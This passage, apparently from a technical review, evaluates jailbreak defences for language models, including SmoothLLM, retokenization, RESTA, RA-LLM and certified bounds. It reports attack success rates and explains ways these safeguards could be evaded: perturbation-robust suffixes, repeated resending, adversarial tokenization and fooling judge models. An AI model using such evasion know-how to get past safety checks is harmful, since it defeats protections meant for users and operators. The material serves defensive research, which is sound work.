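If the fit is below a threshold, the software ignores the guess and returns the answer. This helps ordinary users, but a harmful answer also goes out unchecked if the second model cannot work out what prompted it. Wang and colleagues mention that the second model may not be able to handle answers in cipher.

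Backtranslation did better than paraphrasing in most of the tests. On Vicuna-13B, it reduced GCG's success rate to 2% and AutoDAN's to 4%, compared with 16% and 70% for paraphrasing. When PAIR refined its prompts against the defended system, it succeeded 24% of the time on GPT-3.5, 6% on Llama-2-13B and 44% on Vicuna. These rates are all lower than those for paraphrasing, although 44% is still high. The scoring also favoured every defence, because GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

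The average quality rating fell by about 0.1 on GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 and by 0.46 on Vicuna. Generating the extra text roughly doubled the time per benign question on Vicuna, from 42 to 87 seconds. Most of the added time is avoidable, because a refusal is usually recognisable from its opening words. When the researchers stopped the second response after 20 tokens, the time fell to 50 seconds and the defence worked almost as well.

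Wang and colleagues did not run an adaptive white-box attack. GCG needs a probability for its target text, and it is not obvious how to define that probability when one model's output passes through another. This makes such an attack harder to design, but it is not evidence that the defence would withstand one.

### Retokenization

A milder way to disturb a suffix is to change its tokens but not its text. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order, learned by counting frequent pairs in a large body of text. This gives every text one standard tokenization, although many other token sequences would spell the same characters. For example, "studying" may be a single token, but "study" followed by "ing" is equally valid.

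BPE-dropout skips some of these joins at random. If it skips the one that would attach "ing" to "study", the word stays in two pieces. A dropout rate of 0 gives the standard tokenization, and a rate of 1 splits the text into single characters or bytes. Jain and colleagues reasoned that a suffix may depend on a particular combination of tokens, while models should still understand ordinary text because they see many misspelt and broken words in training. Of the rates they tried, 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco.

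| Model | With suffix, standard tokens | With suffix, dropout 0.4 | No suffix, standard tokens | No suffix, dropout 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The suffixes still succeeded about half the time on the first two models, so retokenization is a weaker defence than paraphrasing. The Falcon results are weak evidence either way. The search for suffixes had not used Falcon, and the model complied slightly less often with the suffix than without it, so retokenization had no working attack to disrupt.

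Retokenization also has drawbacks for ordinary users. Splitting words into more tokens requires more computation and leaves less room for text. At a dropout of 0.4, the share of AlpacaEval answers that the judge preferred fell from 54% to 48% for Vicuna and from 53% to 49% for Guanaco.

The researchers tried one adaptive attack, a suffix of separate single characters, which dropout cannot break up further. It did no better than the original suffix on Vicuna or Guanaco. But they had optimised it without dropout, so this was a mild test. An attacker who ran the search with dropout on could look for suffixes that work across many tokenizations.

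### Unusual tokens and weaker refusals

The more worrying result is the rise on Vicuna with no suffix, from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues read the outputs and found them coherent, so the rise was not just the judge mistaking gibberish for compliance. They suspected that refusal training works on normally tokenized requests but carries over poorly to requests whose tokens have been split up. Later work supports this explanation, though a rise of five percentage points on one small model would not establish it alone.

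In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) left the text of harmful requests unchanged and varied only how it was split into tokens. To check that meaning survives, they first tested three open-weight models, with one to seven billion parameters, on 15 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy declined gradually as the tokenization moved away from the standard one. They then scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more relevant and complete answers. Searching for tokenizations that favoured compliance raised the average score on AdvBench from 0.02 to 0.28 on Llama 3, to 0.15 on Gemma 2 and to 0.21 on OLMo 2. For one request, they also drew tokenizations at random, much as BPE-dropout does, and those far enough from the standard one also produced unsafe answers.

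An API user sends text and so cannot normally choose its tokenization. If the operator retokenizes prompts at random, some will get unusual tokenizations, and an attacker can resend a plain harmful request until one of these gets the model to comply.

Li, Wu and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*. A model learns to read messy text from the web but learns to refuse from clean text. They scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets for deliberately broken-up words and found none. In five model families, an optimiser that chose where to break up words made the model favour a compliant opening word on 80% to 100% of the requests it would otherwise have refused. About half of those shifts led to a harmful answer. Random edits are much less damaging. Only 13% to 25% of single-character edits shifted the preference noticeably, and those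 tended to fall in the words that carry the harmful meaning. This weaker effect is consistent with the modest rise on Vicuna under random dropout.

Jain and colleagues guessed that developers could solve the problem with BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, so that models learn to refuse broken requests as well. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach by fine-tuning models on misspelt and broken-up harmful prompts paired with refusals. The training stopped the attacks in three of the five model families, but it also raised those models' refusal rates on harmless requests by 19 to 61 percentage points. A second training method, which rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer, did not protect models reliably in any configuration. The experiments used light fine-tuning on mostly small models, so a developer who included broken text throughout safety training might do better.

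## Random perturbation and voting: SmoothLLM and its successors

A paraphraser gives the aligned model one altered prompt, and the defence fails if the attack survives in that version. Smoothing depends less on any single alteration, because the operator makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt, runs the model on each and combines the results. The method comes from image classification, where randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted it to jailbreaks by changing characters in the prompt at random.

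### How fragile suffixes are

The defence relies on GCG suffixes easily losing their effect when characters change. Robey and colleagues ran GCG on the AdvBench behaviours, and it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-13B and about 52% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then altered between 5% and 20% of the characters in one of three ways. An insertion adds a random character after each selected one, a swap replaces each selected character with a random one, and a patch overwrites a block of consecutive characters. The success rate fell by at least half in nearly every case.

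SmoothLLM reports that altering 10% of the characters brings the success rate below 1%. The text attributes this result to insertions and patches, but the chart's caption attributes it to swaps. According to the appendix, the chart comes from running the complete defence with two to ten copies, so it doesn't show what happens to a single altered suffix. With two copies and 10% swaps, 13.9% of attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. That is a very large fall from 98%, but it means an attack with a single altered copy must succeed well over 1% of the time.

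Changing a small share of a suffix's characters damages a much larger share of its tokens. The Vicuna suffixes averaged 106 characters, or about five per token if they had GCG's usual 20 tokens. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-character token stays intact only 59% of the time, so the swaps damage about eight of the 20 tokens. A damaged token will often also split into several others. The swaps damage the request in front of the suffix just as much, but a model can usually still read it.

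### The algorithm

SmoothLLM has five steps:

1. The software makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters q% of the characters in each. It alters the whole prompt, because it doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where one would be.
2. The aligned model answers every copy.
3. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the vote is "jailbreak". Otherwise it is "no jailbreak".
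5. The software picks an answer at random from those that agree with the vote and returns it.

The judge in the GCG experiments was the refusal-phrase rule, which labels any answer without a refusal phrase a jailbreak, even a good answer to a question about cooking. A harmless prompt therefore usually gets a "jailbreak" vote, and the user should receive one of the answers. This helps explain why step 5 returns an answer labelled a jailbreak after a "jailbreak" vote, which otherwise looks strange. With this judge, the vote measures only whether the model tends to refuse the altered prompts.

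Voting helps if the attack fails on most of the altered copies. If each of ten copies has a 20% chance of still producing a jailbreak, more than half of them will do so only about 0.6% of the time. But voting strengthens whichever outcome is more common, so an attack that survives 70% of the alterations would win the vote 85% of the time. Robey and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the defence, assuming that a suffix fails whenever a fixed number of its characters change.

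### Results against GCG

Even a second copy makes a big difference. The table shows GCG's success rates with two copies and 10% of the characters altered.

| Model | No defence | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Patches are probably weaker because they often miss the suffix. The average attacked prompt for Vicuna had 179 characters, and the last 106 were the suffix. A 17-character patch placed at random falls entirely within the request about 35% of the time. Swaps and insertions are spread over the whole prompt, so they nearly always alter the suffix.

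With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. With four copies or fewer, though, altering 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher success rate than altering fewer. At that level the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the phrase rule counted this reply as a jailbreak.

The scoring can also make the defence look better than it is. The same judge supplies the votes inside SmoothLLM and scores the attack afterwards. After a "no jailbreak" vote, the software returns an answer that the judge has already passed, so that answer can't count as a successful attack. If the phrase rule misses a harmful answer, the mistake never appears in the results.

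In their main comparison of attacks, the researchers tried many combinations of N and q and reported the best one for each model, which an operator facing unknown attacks can't do. In another test, on the JailbreakBench requests, they fixed the settings at ten copies and 5% alteration, and SmoothLLM reduced GCG's average success rate across four models from 23.75% to 0.75%. A plain perplexity filter reduced it to 0.5% without generating any extra answers.

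Later results also favour perplexity filtering against ordinary GCG. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, found that a perplexity threshold could catch every GCG prompt aimed at Vicuna while rejecting less than 1% of two sets of benign prompts. SmoothLLM is therefore worth its extra computation mainly if it stops attacks that a perplexity filter lets through.

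### Why readable jailbreaks survive

Its record against readable attacks is mixed. In the test with fixed settings, Robey and colleagues also used PAIR.

| Model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, perplexity filter | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

SmoothLLM did better than the filter on all four models, but it still let through about half of the successful attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4. A PAIR prompt works through its meaning, and most sentences keep their meaning when 5% of their characters change. If the model can read the pretext in most copies, the attack passes the vote. The attacks that fail may depend on particular words, or the changed characters may weaken the pretext enough for the model to refuse.

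The choice of settings seems to matter here too. PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of 29 with the best settings for each model, and by a factor of about six, from 76% to 12%, with fixed settings. However, the two experiments may also have used different judges.

Other groups found SmoothLLM somewhat weaker in their tests. Hase and colleagues ran it with ten copies and 10% swaps on Vicuna. GCG succeeded 7% of the time and PAIR 65.8%, compared with 94% and 84.1% without a defence. They also cite a JailbreakBench result in which a random-search attack succeeded 68% of the time on Vicuna despite SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues had reported near-zero rates for a random-search attack. The difference may be partly because the JailbreakBench attack combines a suffix with a long handwritten template, which is readable and so should survive some typing errors.

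The preprint of *SmoothLLM* claimed state-of-the-art robustness against four attacks, but in the abstract of the journal version, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) claim only "improved robustness" against them.

### What it costs

An operator who uses ten copies generates ten answers and returns one. The user does not have to wait ten times as long, because the copies can run in parallel. On Vicuna with swaps, going from two copies to ten raised the average time per prompt only from 3.66 to 4.21 seconds. On a busy service, though, the extra computation takes capacity away from other users.

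Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker bears most of the computation, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to answer a prompt. This comparison counts only one prompt, but the operator runs the defence on every prompt, and almost all of them are harmless. With ten copies, each prompt takes nine extra queries, so after about 28,000 prompts the operator has made more extra queries than GCG needs to produce one suffix. An attacker who finds a universal suffix can also reuse it.

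The alterations also make answers worse. The table shows accuracy for Llama-2 with 20 copies on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

| Test | No defence | Patches, 2% | Patches, 5% | Swaps, 2% | Swaps, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 76.7% | 72.6% | 70.3% | 69.2% | 64.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8% | 31.6% | 25.6% | 32.2% | 24.8% |

The SmoothLLM paper highlights a fall in PIQA accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and calls it modest, but PIQA offers two options per question, so guessing gives 50% and the fall removes about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. That result is also for patches, the alteration that works least well against GCG. With swaps, which cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, the model loses nearly half of its advantage. On OpenBookQA, which has four options, altering 5% of the characters lowers accuracy to about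 the level of guessing.

Performance on open-ended tasks also drops. Hase and colleagues found that Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.5% to 27.8% with 10% swaps. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, accuracy fell from 47% to 24%. Jain and colleagues measured much smaller losses from paraphrasing, though their models and settings were different.

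Robey and colleagues propose a variant that should avoid the damage by having the model answer the original prompt unless its answers to all N perturbed copies are jailbreaks. With this variant, instruction-following accuracy matched that of the undefended model. GCG's success rate stayed at 2% or below on all four models, and PAIR's was about the same as with ordinary SmoothLLM.

As written, though, this rule would let most suffixes through. A GCG attack usually fails on at least one copy, so the vote would be "no jailbreak" and the model would answer the original prompt with the suffix intact. The low success rates must come from a different rule, perhaps one that answers the original prompt only if none of the copies leads to a refusal.

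### The adaptive test in *SmoothLLM*

The results above mostly concern attacks built on undefended models. GCG can't directly optimise a suffix against SmoothLLM, because random sampling and a yes-or-no vote have no useful gradient. An attacker could try averaging the loss over several altered copies of the prompt, but changing characters changes the number of tokens in each copy, so the gradients have different shapes and GCG can't add them together.

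Robey and colleagues worked around this with a surrogate defence that replaces random tokens in the suffix instead of random characters. Every copy then has the same number of tokens, so GCG can minimise the average loss. The suffixes they computed against the surrogate did no better than ordinary ones on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies.

This is a fairly weak test because the surrogate differs from the real defence in important ways. Replacing 10% of the tokens in a 20-token suffix changes two of them, while swapping 10% of the characters damages about eight. If the researchers used the same percentage for both, they trained the suffixes against much milder changes than the real defence makes. Token replacement also doesn't produce the broken words that character swaps do, and the surrogate left the request untouched.

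A closer test seems possible. GCG doesn't need gradients when it computes each candidate's actual loss, so that step can use copies with different numbers of tokens. Random search doesn't use gradients at all. Either method would take more computation and might still fail, because a suffix that still works after many random alterations may be much harder to find. But the lack of a gradient hinders only one algorithm and doesn't show that robust suffixes don't exist.

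The randomness also means that a suffix that fails once may succeed when the attacker sends it again. If a suffix has a 1% chance of passing each vote, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. The published averages don't show how much resending would help. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every suffix works occasionally, or that one in a hundred works nearly every time.

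### Whether the judge does most of the work

SmoothLLM needs a judge, and an operator with a good judge could instead check the model's answer to the original prompt and block it if it is harmful. This would need only one answer and one judgement, and it wouldn't damage the prompt. The fair comparison for SmoothLLM is therefore the same judge used once, without perturbation.

The strength of this objection depends on the type of judge. The phrase rule detects refusals, not harm, so it would be useless without the perturbation. If the model has already refused, there is nothing to block, and if it hasn't, the rule can't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one. A defence that uses this rule therefore relies on the perturbation to restore refusals that the suffix had suppressed. But if the judge can detect harmful content, as the classifier used in some of the PAIR experiments is meant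 to do, the perturbation may add little.

The scoring in *SmoothLLM* can't settle this. If the same judge screens the answers and counts the successful attacks, a defence that screens each answer once and replaces every flagged one with a refusal will have a measured attack success rate of exactly zero. A fair test needs screening and scoring to be at least partly separate.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides something close to it. One of its baselines is a filter in which the target model screens its own answer once. GPT-3.5 scored the attacks, all of which came from searches on undefended models.

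| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Random search | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 97.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 86.9% |
| Vicuna, filter used once | 5.3% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 68.4% |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM with swaps | 2.7% | 50.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-3.5, none | 53.3% | 76.0% | 85.3% | 94.8% |
| GPT-3.5, filter used once | 4.0% | 9.3% | 7.3% | 84.8% |
| GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM with swaps | 1.3% | 33.7% | 10.9% | 74.3% |

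The filter did slightly worse than SmoothLLM against GCG but better against the other two attacks. It also did less damage to ordinary answers and needs far fewer calls to the model. The comparison is imperfect because the filter and the vote used different judges. Ji and colleagues describe using GPT-3.5 both as the judge for the vote in the smoothing defences and to score the attacks, which would tend to favour smoothing.

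A judge model trained to detect unsafe content does better still against these attacks. Hase and colleagues gave one, Llama-Guard-3, the stored prompts and answers from attacks on undefended Vicuna. It caught 79 of 80 successful GCG attacks, 55 of 69 successful PAIR attacks and all 89 successful random-search attacks. SmoothLLM let through 65.8% of the PAIR prompts on Vicuna.

The guard also flagged 27 of the 44 attacks that had failed, a false-positive rate that Hase and colleagues describe as quite high. But those prompts still contained harmful requests, so blocking them would hardly affect ordinary users. A better measure would be how often the guard blocks innocent conversations, which this experiment did not test. The drop on AlpacaEval in the table above suggests that wrongly blocking harmless content can be a serious problem with a weak judge. Ji and colleagues attribute this drop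 to models screening harmless answers too cautiously.

There are still reasons to avoid relying on an output judge. Hase and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to fool the judge and the target at the same time. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, add that models often mistake harmless text for harmful because of individual words, and that "harmful" doesn't clearly cover some rules, such as those about privacy. These are good reasons to combine a judge with other defences, but they don't show that random character changes are the best one to add.

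### Dropping tokens and checking for refusals

RA-LLM, the defence that Cao and colleagues propose, relies on the model's own refusals instead of a judge of harm. The model first answers the original prompt, and if it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the software makes several copies of the prompt, randomly drops a share of the tokens from each, and checks whether the model's answers to them open with phrases such as "I'm sorry". If the share of refusals exceeds a threshold t, the software rejects the prompt; otherwise, the user gets the answer to the original prompt.

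RA-LLM has two practical advantages over SmoothLLM. A harmless prompt that passes the check gets an undamaged answer, and the check needs only about the first ten tokens of the answer to each copy. With ten copies and answers of 300 tokens, RA-LLM would generate about 100 extra tokens, whereas SmoothLLM would generate 3,000 tokens in total.

If the threshold t were zero, a single refusal would block the prompt, and dropping words can cause a refusal even when the prompt is harmless. In Cao and colleagues' example, "Do you like apples?" can become "Do you apples?". A model may apologise for not understanding, and the software would mistake this for a safety refusal. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless prompts but lets through attacks that survive most of the deletions.

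RA-LLM reportedly reduced attack success rates from nearly 100% to around 10% or less, both for optimised suffixes and for popular handwritten jailbreaks. The result for handwritten jailbreaks is better than SmoothLLM's trouble with PAIR would suggest. Deleting many words damages a pretext more than changing some letters does, and a low threshold means a minority of refusals is enough to block a prompt.

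### Altering the wording but keeping the meaning

SmoothLLM harms ordinary prompts because it alters them without regard to meaning. SemanticSmooth, introduced by Ji and colleagues, keeps the copies and the vote but has the target model rewrite each copy. It uses seven types of rewriting: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting as markdown. The model samples its words at random, so repeating a type of rewriting gives different copies.

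No single type was best at everything. On Vicuna, summarising gave the most protection, presumably because a summary leaves out both gibberish and elaborate pretexts, but it also leaves out details that an honest user needs. Correcting the spelling did little harm and stopped fewer attacks. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the type of rewriting for each prompt. It consists of a pretrained sentence encoder and one added layer, and training maximises

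reward = −J(answer to rewritten attack) + C(answer to rewritten harmless prompt)

where J is 1 if the model complies and −1 if it refuses, and C is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

| Rewriting on Vicuna | GCG | PAIR | Random search | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling only | 16.7% | 56.7% | 54.7% | 81.9% |
| Summary only | 5.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% | 63.1% |
| Random choice among seven | 8.7% | 46.7% | 47.3% | 68.2% |
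| Learned choice among seven | 4.0% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 84.4% |

The learned choice beat each individual type of rewriting on all four measures, and its AlpacaEval score was close to the undefended model's 86.9%. It also beat the single-use filter on all four, so smoothing can improve on a simple filter. However, it requires a rewriting, an answer and a judgement for every copy.

It is less clear what the network has learned. The easiest way to earn a high reward is to recognise attacks and rewrite them harshly, for example by summarising them, while rewriting everything else mildly. If it does this, much of the improvement comes from an attack detector trained on known attacks. A jailbreak that the network failed to recognise would then get only a mild rewriting, such as spelling correction, which on its own left PAIR with a success rate of 56.7%.

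### Adding noise to embeddings

RESTA, from Hase and colleagues, leaves the text alone and adds random noise to the embeddings of its tokens. Swapping a letter can turn one word into unrelated fragments, whereas a small change to an embedding should leave the meaning roughly intact. The researchers tried several types of noise. One of them changes only the length of each embedding and keeps its direction:

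noisy embedding = e + z × e/‖e‖

where e is the original embedding, ‖e‖ is its length and z is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The idea is that much of a token's meaning may lie in the direction.

RESTA also votes differently, on individual tokens, so it needs no judge. The model predicts the next token for ten noisy copies of the prompt in parallel, and the most common prediction is added to all ten. After 20 tokens, the extra generation stops, and the model finishes the answer from the original prompt and those 20 tokens. If the vote has produced a refusal, the model will usually continue it.

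The table shows results on Vicuna-13B, with noise that changes only the length of the embeddings.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swaps | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA stopped more attacks than SmoothLLM and kept much more of the model's response quality on AlpacaEval. Its advantage on IFEval was small, perhaps because exact instructions are easier to disturb than the general sense of a request. With less noise (σ = 0.4), IFEval accuracy recovered to 44.4%, but PAIR's success rate rose to 50%.

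To check whether the noise mattered, Hase and colleagues kept RESTA's token voting but replaced the noise with character changes. GCG then succeeded 44% of the time, and the AlpacaEval score was 47.5%. Token voting alone therefore does not explain the improvement.

The comparison with SmoothLLM somewhat favours RESTA, because the researchers tried many noise levels for RESTA and chose different types of noise for different attacks, but ran SmoothLLM only with its default settings. An operator would have to choose one setting before knowing which attack was coming. The researchers also used stored attack prompts built without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack may be easier to construct against RESTA than against SmoothLLM. Noise on embeddings doesn't change the number of tokens, so an attacker with the weights could average the gradients over noisy copies, which SmoothLLM's character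 changes prevent.

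## What the certificates prove and what they assume

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a defence succeeds at least a certain share of the time against every attack that meets stated conditions, whereas a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Robey and colleagues prove such a certificate for SmoothLLM's vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt. The proof needs only elementary probability, so the certificate's reliability depends mainly on whether its assumption about suffixes holds.

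### The bound for SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change. If k is 6, the attack still works after any five characters change but fails after any six do. They describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption and cite their experiments on altered suffixes as support.

Under this assumption, a copy is safe if at least k changes land in the suffix. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the software picks M characters at random to change. The number that land in the suffix, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many red balls turn up in a handful drawn from an urn:

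P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the ways to put i changes in the suffix and the rest in the request, and the denominator counts all the ways to place M changes. Summing P(X = i) over i ≥ k gives α, the chance that one copy is safe.

The software alters each of the N copies independently, so the vote works like N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. SmoothLLM returns a jailbreak only if more than half of the copies produce one. It therefore succeeds if at least half are safe:

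P(success) = sum of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

The full version in *SmoothLLM* also allows for the one-in-100 chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character. The preprint mistakenly prints C(M, i) where the formula needs C(m_S, i). With this misprint, the formula would give a guarantee close to zero for typical prompts. The researchers report high guarantees, so they probably used the correct formula in their calculations.

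The proof also has a gap. The definition of k-unstable covers changes to the suffix only, but SmoothLLM alters the request as well. The proof therefore also has to assume that damage to the request doesn't affect whether the jailbreak works. This is probably a minor problem, because a damaged request usually makes a useful harmful answer less likely, although unusual tokens can also weaken refusals slightly.

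### Suffixes that sometimes survive

The more serious problem is that real suffixes have no sharp threshold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, generated attacks for 500 harmful requests on Llama-2 and Vicuna, both with seven billion parameters, and counted how many still worked as more characters changed. The success rate fell steeply over the first few changes and then levelled off above zero. It fitted this curve well:

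success rate after i changes ≈ a × e^(−b × i) + c

For GCG on Llama-2 with randomly swapped characters, a was 0.292, b was 0.376 and c was 0.013. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If every change has the same chance of hitting one of them, the share of attacks that still work shrinks by a constant factor with each change. A b of 0.376 corresponds to about a 31% chance that a given change hits a critical character.

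The constant c is the floor, the attack success rate that remains however many characters change. Here it was 1.3%, but it was 4.3% when the software overwrote a block of consecutive characters instead. Part of the floor may come from the jailbreak detector, since the researchers note that the floor depends on how the detector handles each model's outputs. A detector that counts gibberish as a jailbreak would produce a floor even if no attack still worked.

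Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the sharp threshold with a probability. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, when at least k of its characters have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. The chance that one copy is safe then has a lower bound:

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

Setting ε to zero recovers the original threshold. The bound is conservative because it counts every copy with fewer than k changes as a successful jailbreak, although many of those copies would be safe. The new definition also closes the gap in the earlier proof by covering prompts in which both the request and the suffix have changed.

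### A worked example

The SmoothLLM paper gives the example of an organisation that wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama-2 at least 95% of the time, so ε is 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the 240.

On average, ten of the 24 changes land in the suffix. The chance that at least six do is 97.8%, and multiplying by 0.95 gives a 92.9% chance that one copy is safe. The middle column of the table shows the effect of the vote. The last column repeats the calculation for a much sturdier suffix, which still works 60% of the time after six or more changes.

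| Copies | Guaranteed success, ε = 0.05 | Guaranteed success, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 39.1% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 33.9% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 34.5% |
| 11 | 99.996% | 22.7% |

An even number of copies does better than the odd numbers next to it because SmoothLLM treats a tie as safe. With two copies, one safe copy is enough. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for the 95% target, but by their formula two exceed it. The extra copies are more useful against an attacker who keeps trying. If an attacker sent the same prompt 100 times, two copies would guarantee about a 60% chance of stopping every attempt, and ten would guarantee 99.8%.

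With the sturdier suffix, adding copies to the vote lowers the guaranteed success rate, from 39.1% with one copy to 22.7% with 11, and from 62.9% with two to 34.5% with ten. The caution built into the bound doesn't explain the drop. Even if every copy with fewer than six changes were safe, a single copy would be safe only 41% of the time, still less than half.

So the vote amplifies whichever side is ahead. In this example, the guarantee for one copy drops below half when ε reaches about 0.49. An attack therefore has to be fairly robust to turn the vote in its favour, and at an ε of 0.3, ten copies would still guarantee that the defence succeeds 94% of the time. But the operator cannot tell from the formula whether the next attack's ε will be above or below the 0.49 threshold.

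### One ε for many suffixes

The formula requires ε for a particular suffix, but the fitted curve gives an average over many suffixes. If every suffix survives 5% of heavy alterations, a vote over ten altered copies stops nearly all attacks. But if 5% of suffixes survive every alteration and the rest survive none, about 5% of attacks succeed regardless of the number of copies.

Measured results suggest that some suffixes are much sturdier than others. Hase and colleagues found a 7% success rate for GCG against SmoothLLM on Vicuna, far above the 0.002% the worked example allows. The comparison is rough because the example uses Llama-2 and the judges may have differed. Still, if all suffixes were equally fragile, it would take a large error in ε to explain the gap. With ten copies and the example's other numbers unchanged, ε would have to be above 0.3.

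The curve may also make working suffixes look more fragile than they are. Extended back to zero changes, it gives a success rate of about 31%, which suggests that most of the suffixes didn't work on Llama-2 even before any changes. Including these suffixes lowers the success rate at every point on the curve. At six changes the fitted curve gives 4%, but if the suffixes that failed at first also failed after every alteration, the ones that did work at first would still work about 14% of the time.

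### Suffixes that nobody has seen yet

The main objection to both SmoothLLM certificates is that they depend on the properties of suffixes produced by existing attacks. GCG does not optimise for suffixes that survive random changes, because its loss measures only how well the exact string works. An attacker who expects such changes can search for a suffix that withstands them. If the search succeeds, k or ε rises. The proof is still valid, but the certificate computed from the old suffixes does not apply to the new attack, whose suffixes violate its premise.

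Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker can't see the random choices or adjust the suffix in response to the altered copies during a run. An attacker who prepares in advance a suffix that better withstands alteration would satisfy this assumption. But Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured ε on ordinary GCG and PAIR attacks, so their figures wouldn't cover that attacker.

They repeat Robey and colleagues' reply that an adaptive version of GCG is hard to build, but concede that attacks through a surrogate defence are possible in theory. This reply concerns how hard sturdy suffixes are to find. A guarantee against unseen attacks would need a limit on how sturdy a suffix can be, which the reply doesn't give.

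Kumarappan and Mehrotra also say that an operator should refit the curve for each model and type of attack. This is reasonable advice, and the formula is useful for choosing the number of copies once an operator has good data on a threat. But fitting the curve to a sample of attacks makes the certificate more like a forecast, which holds as long as future attacks resemble that sample.

The results depend heavily on the type of attack. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value. The formula also fits PAIR less naturally, because a PAIR prompt mixes the request with the pretext and has no separate suffix in which to count changes.

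The researchers also note that they tested only models with seven billion parameters, that the fitted numbers may not carry over to other models, and that the changes may not act independently when an attack relies on particular linguistic structures. Both models date from 2023.

### How the guarantee for images avoids this

Randomised smoothing for images, which inspired SmoothLLM, needs no such assumption about the attack's fragility. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee for it with Gaussian noise. If the leading label wins a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half, no attacker can change the result by altering the image by less than a distance R:

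R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the votes is safe within a distance of 0.64, and one that wins 99% is safe within 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white or change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255.

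The proof works because many noisy images could plausibly have come from either of two similar originals, and the classifier has to give such an image the same label whichever one it came from. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would lose the most votes when the image moves a given distance, and R is the distance at which that classifier would lose its majority. The proof therefore holds for any classifier, however large or irregular, and against any attack that stays within R.

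The only unknown is p, which an operator can measure for each image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which kept the chance of overstating the safe distance below 0.1%. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took 110 seconds. The method classified 49% of the images correctly with a guarantee at a distance of 0.5, and 12% at a distance of 3. The noise needed for the larger distance reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

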